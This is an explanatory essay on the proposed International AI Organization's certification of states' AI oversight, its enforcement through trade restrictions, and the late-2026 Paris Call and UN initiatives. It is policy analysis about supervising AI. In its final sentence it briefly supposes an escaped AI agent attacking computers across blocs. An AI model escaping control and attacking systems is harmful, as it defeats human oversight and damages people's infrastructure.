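Before governments can restrict AI from states that supervise it badly, someone has to identify those states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to do this. Under its approach, called jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would certify that a state's oversight meets an international standard, rather than certifying firms or their models. No such organisation exists, but by late 2026 many governments were asking for some form of international oversight.

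### How the proposal works

Member states would first agree on minimum standards for supervising civilian AI. The IAIO would then check whether each applicant had put the standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. The IAIO could not punish anyone itself, so members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop selling specialised chips to those states.

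In a stronger version, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Under most international agreements, governments must decide to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the cost to others. Here the penalty would apply automatically, and governments would have to organise to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would need more political will to launch, and that if a few key markets left, many other states could follow.

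The proposal combines parts of three existing systems. One of them is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering.

| Body | What it examines | Who applies the pressure | What the IAIO would borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | How well states supervise aviation | Governments that restrict access to their airports | Auditing governments, and leaving penalties to importing states |
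| International Maritime Organization | How well states apply shipping rules | Port authorities that detain or refuse ships | Enforcement written into national law, with help for weaker states |
| FATF | Laws against money laundering and, separately, whether they achieve 11 defined outcomes | Banks and governments that respond to its published lists of weak jurisdictions | Judging results as well as rules |

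Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell as a result. ICAO's audits raise the same doubt, because scores have risen fastest in areas where states can show compliance on paper.

### A small country applies

Suppose the imaginary country with a foreign-owned data centre and a handful of officials applies for certification, and the IAIO has adopted the licensing rules that Trager and colleagues sketch as one possible standard. These rules require licences for frontier models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre must account for the chips it buys, protect models from theft and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. It must also report customers who train frontier models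 or use them for high-risk purposes.

| What the country would have to show | Could it borrow this? |
|---|---|
| A law that adopts the international standards | Yes, by copying or citing them |
| A licensing system for developers and models | The rules, yes; with no developers, it would have little to apply them to |
| Regular checks on the data centre | Yes, if the IAIO sent inspectors |
| Penalties when inspectors find a breach | No |
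| Under the stronger version, a ban on AI from uncertified states | The text, yes; customs officers would have to apply it |

The country could therefore meet the first requirement by adopting the IAIO's own text. A law copied from another state would count only if it met the international minimum. California's SB 53 would probably fall short of these licensing rules, because it lets developers release models without a licence and does not regulate data centres. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by the data centre's owner would help even less, because it does not assess the government.

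For this country, the most useful part of the proposal is a monitoring service. The IAIO would inspect firms in a state's territory at that state's request and leave legal penalties to the state. This would save the country the cost of building a technical agency and updating it whenever the standards changed. If the inspectors found that the data centre was renting machines to an unlicensed developer, a local official would only have to read their report and suspend the data centre's licence. Trager and colleagues say that a state using the service would still need a credible link between the inspections and its own enforcement. A country that ignored the report should therefore lose its certificate.

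Certification would let the data centre sell to customers in member states. It would also give the country some evidence of due diligence, though a good audit could not show that officials had responded properly to a later incident. Certification would not guarantee a supply of chips, because exporters could still refuse to sell them for political reasons. A country with no data centre and no AI exports would gain much less. Under the stronger version it would also have to police its imports, so it might reasonably decide to stay out.

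### What would the auditors check?

ICAO's auditors can compare a state's rules with detailed international standards that governments have revised for decades. No comparable text exists for AI, and no government has set a pass mark for loss-of-control behaviour. An IAIO created today could check whether a state had a law, a register and a licensing office, but not whether the tests the law required were adequate.

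Trager and colleagues say their scheme depends on sufficient international agreement about minimum standards. They suggest settling the organisation's structure first, within six months of a global summit, and developing the standards separately. They cite the Chicago Convention as a precedent, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944, but add that many negotiations take much longer. Three years after their proposal, states have not agreed on a structure.

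An early IAIO might do best to audit what outsiders can already verify, such as whether officials can disconnect a data-centre customer within an hour and whether they relayed the last serious warning. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development itself. Someone would still have to decide what those limits should be.

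Numerical thresholds would need constant revision too. In their 2023 sketch, Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the figure that South Korea and California now use. They expected to adjust the number as algorithms became more efficient. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but later lawmakers have chosen higher ones.

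### Products that hide their AI

A customs officer can tell where a ship is registered, but not whether an AI agent wrote the brake software in an imported car or where that agent was trained.

The proposal is also unclear about which parts of a product's supply chain must be in certified jurisdictions. In one passage, members admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain is certified. In another, they require that any AI used to develop the product was trained in a certified jurisdiction. If a software firm in an uncertified country built a customer-service agent on a model trained in a certified one, the first rule would keep the agent out of members' markets, while the second would let it in. Firms in poor countries mostly build on other people's models, so these countries could lose an export industry under the first rule but would hardly be affected by the second.

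Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, which auditors follow from forest to shop, and to techniques for marking digital files. A mark can show which supplier a file came from, but not whether a programmer used an unapproved model to write part of the code. They offer a better answer when they suggest that regulators could rely on one another's supervision instead of tracing every component. That becomes easier as more states join, so tracing would be hardest in the early years, when the organisation was trying to prove its worth.

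A narrower rule covering chips, rented computing power and direct access to models would be much easier to apply, because few companies make the specialised chips and each chip can be in only one data centre at a time. The rule would miss open-weight models running on equipment already in an uncertified country, but a ban on finished goods would miss most of these models too.

### Countries left outside

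Trade penalties could hurt the countries least able to avoid them. The Philippines took about six years to recover its aviation safety rating after the United States downgraded it. A poor country shut out of AI markets for that long would have less money to hire the inspectors it needed to regain access.

The 2023 proposal's main answer to this is the monitoring service, which Trager and colleagues expect some states would use to enter the market sooner. They also want the IAIO to lend experts and promote access to safe AI technology, but they leave open who would pay. The Pacific's shared aviation office depends on donors, and an AI inspection service for poor countries would probably depend on them too. A fair scheme would give a new applicant a few years of market access as soon as it accepted inspectors and began acting on their reports.

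Excluded states might also challenge the restrictions under trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that the World Trade Organization's exceptions for safety and national security would allow the restrictions, provided they were not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They admit that the extent to which trade agreements cover AI is debatable. A country with no AI developers could plausibly argue that it is arbitrary to block its software just because the country has no office for licensing developers.

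### The United States and China

The FAA could put pressure on the Philippines because Philippine airlines needed access to American airports. An IAIO would not have similar leverage over the United States. If it refused to certify the United States, members would have to stop using American models, and most would abandon the IAIO instead.

That refusal is a realistic possibility. None of the three American state laws on frontier models requires a licence. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), President Donald Trump brought technology executives together in September 2026 to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. The founders of an IAIO would therefore have to choose between a standard the United States already met and a stronger one they could not enforce against it.

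Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. Some governments might use audits to learn rival companies' secrets. To prevent this, national regulators would inspect their own leading developers and keep technical details from international staff. The states most advanced in AI could also have reserved seats on the board, as leading nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

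These concessions might persuade Washington and Beijing to join, but they would weaken the audits where the danger is greatest. The IAIO could send its own inspectors to a small country's data centre, but it would judge the American and Chinese regulators largely on what those regulators chose to disclose. A small state relying on an IAIO certificate for either country would be trusting an audit based on little evidence.

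### What governments were asking for in late 2026

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November a smaller group adopted the Paris Call, whose text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

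Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A developer could keep that promise without changing its practices. Signatories also committed to safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. The word "recognized" leaves room for a low-capacity state to adopt another country's standard. The developers also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, a small ministry could compare results that it can hardly compare now.

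The Dutch text lists nine states, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

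UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. The UN's news service, republished in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quotes a more modest request to "begin discussions", which governments could meet by holding a single conference. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue either version.

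Guterres's framework would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that need it. The next day he told the Security Council that AI makers should be as accountable as those in aviation and medicine (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He asked for oversight of models and companies but did not propose audits of governments, so his proposals do not amount to an IAIO. He has separately proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, which could pay for the kind of help Trager and colleagues had in mind.

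Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said that this should be a condition of sale. Such a condition would not require a new organisation. One small country may struggle to get a frontier developer to accept it, but a regional group buying together would have a better chance.

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have also been talking to each other. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump then spoke of joint guardrails without giving details. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the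 two countries, but others would benefit only if one of the two passed the warnings on.

### Are rival blocs likely?

Trager and colleagues discuss a club of like-minded countries as an alternative to a global body. A club could start sooner and share sensitive findings more freely, but states outside it would have less reason to respect its standards. The Paris Call could grow into such a club. allAfrica reported that by the time of the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders among its signatories and wanted acceptance of its principles to become a condition of market access. Loss of market access is also the IAIO's main penalty, but Macron's proposal does not include the IAIO's audits.

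China prefers a system centred on the UN, and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese researchers, supports the UN-centred approach and criticises technology export controls as zero-sum thinking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led that work and co-wrote the IAIO proposal, so experts in the two camps broadly agree on the need for common standards. Their governments disagree much more about chips, and Beijing would see a certification scheme that cut off chip exports as a renamed version of existing American policy.

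Mutual recognition might keep the camps cooperating. A Chinese institute and a European one could agree on a few tests, repeat some of each other's work and then accept each other's results for those tests alone, without approving each other's whole system of regulation. But each would need access to the exact models the other had tested, and companies on both sides would resist giving it.

Loose, overlapping groups seem more likely than two closed blocs, because many countries want to buy from both sides and few would gain by choosing one. Brunei already accepts both American and Chinese aircraft type certificates, which is fairly safe because the Chicago Convention sets a minimum standard for every country's aircraft. Without such a minimum for AI, a state that accepted either side's certificates would let developers choose the easier test.

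The groups could still become rival blocs if a large market refused to deal with countries that recognised the other group's certificates. A small state can prepare by specifying in law what a certifier must do, instead of naming one bloc's certifiers. It should also refuse any agreement that would stop it from passing incident warnings to countries in the other bloc, since an escaped agent can attack computers in both blocs.
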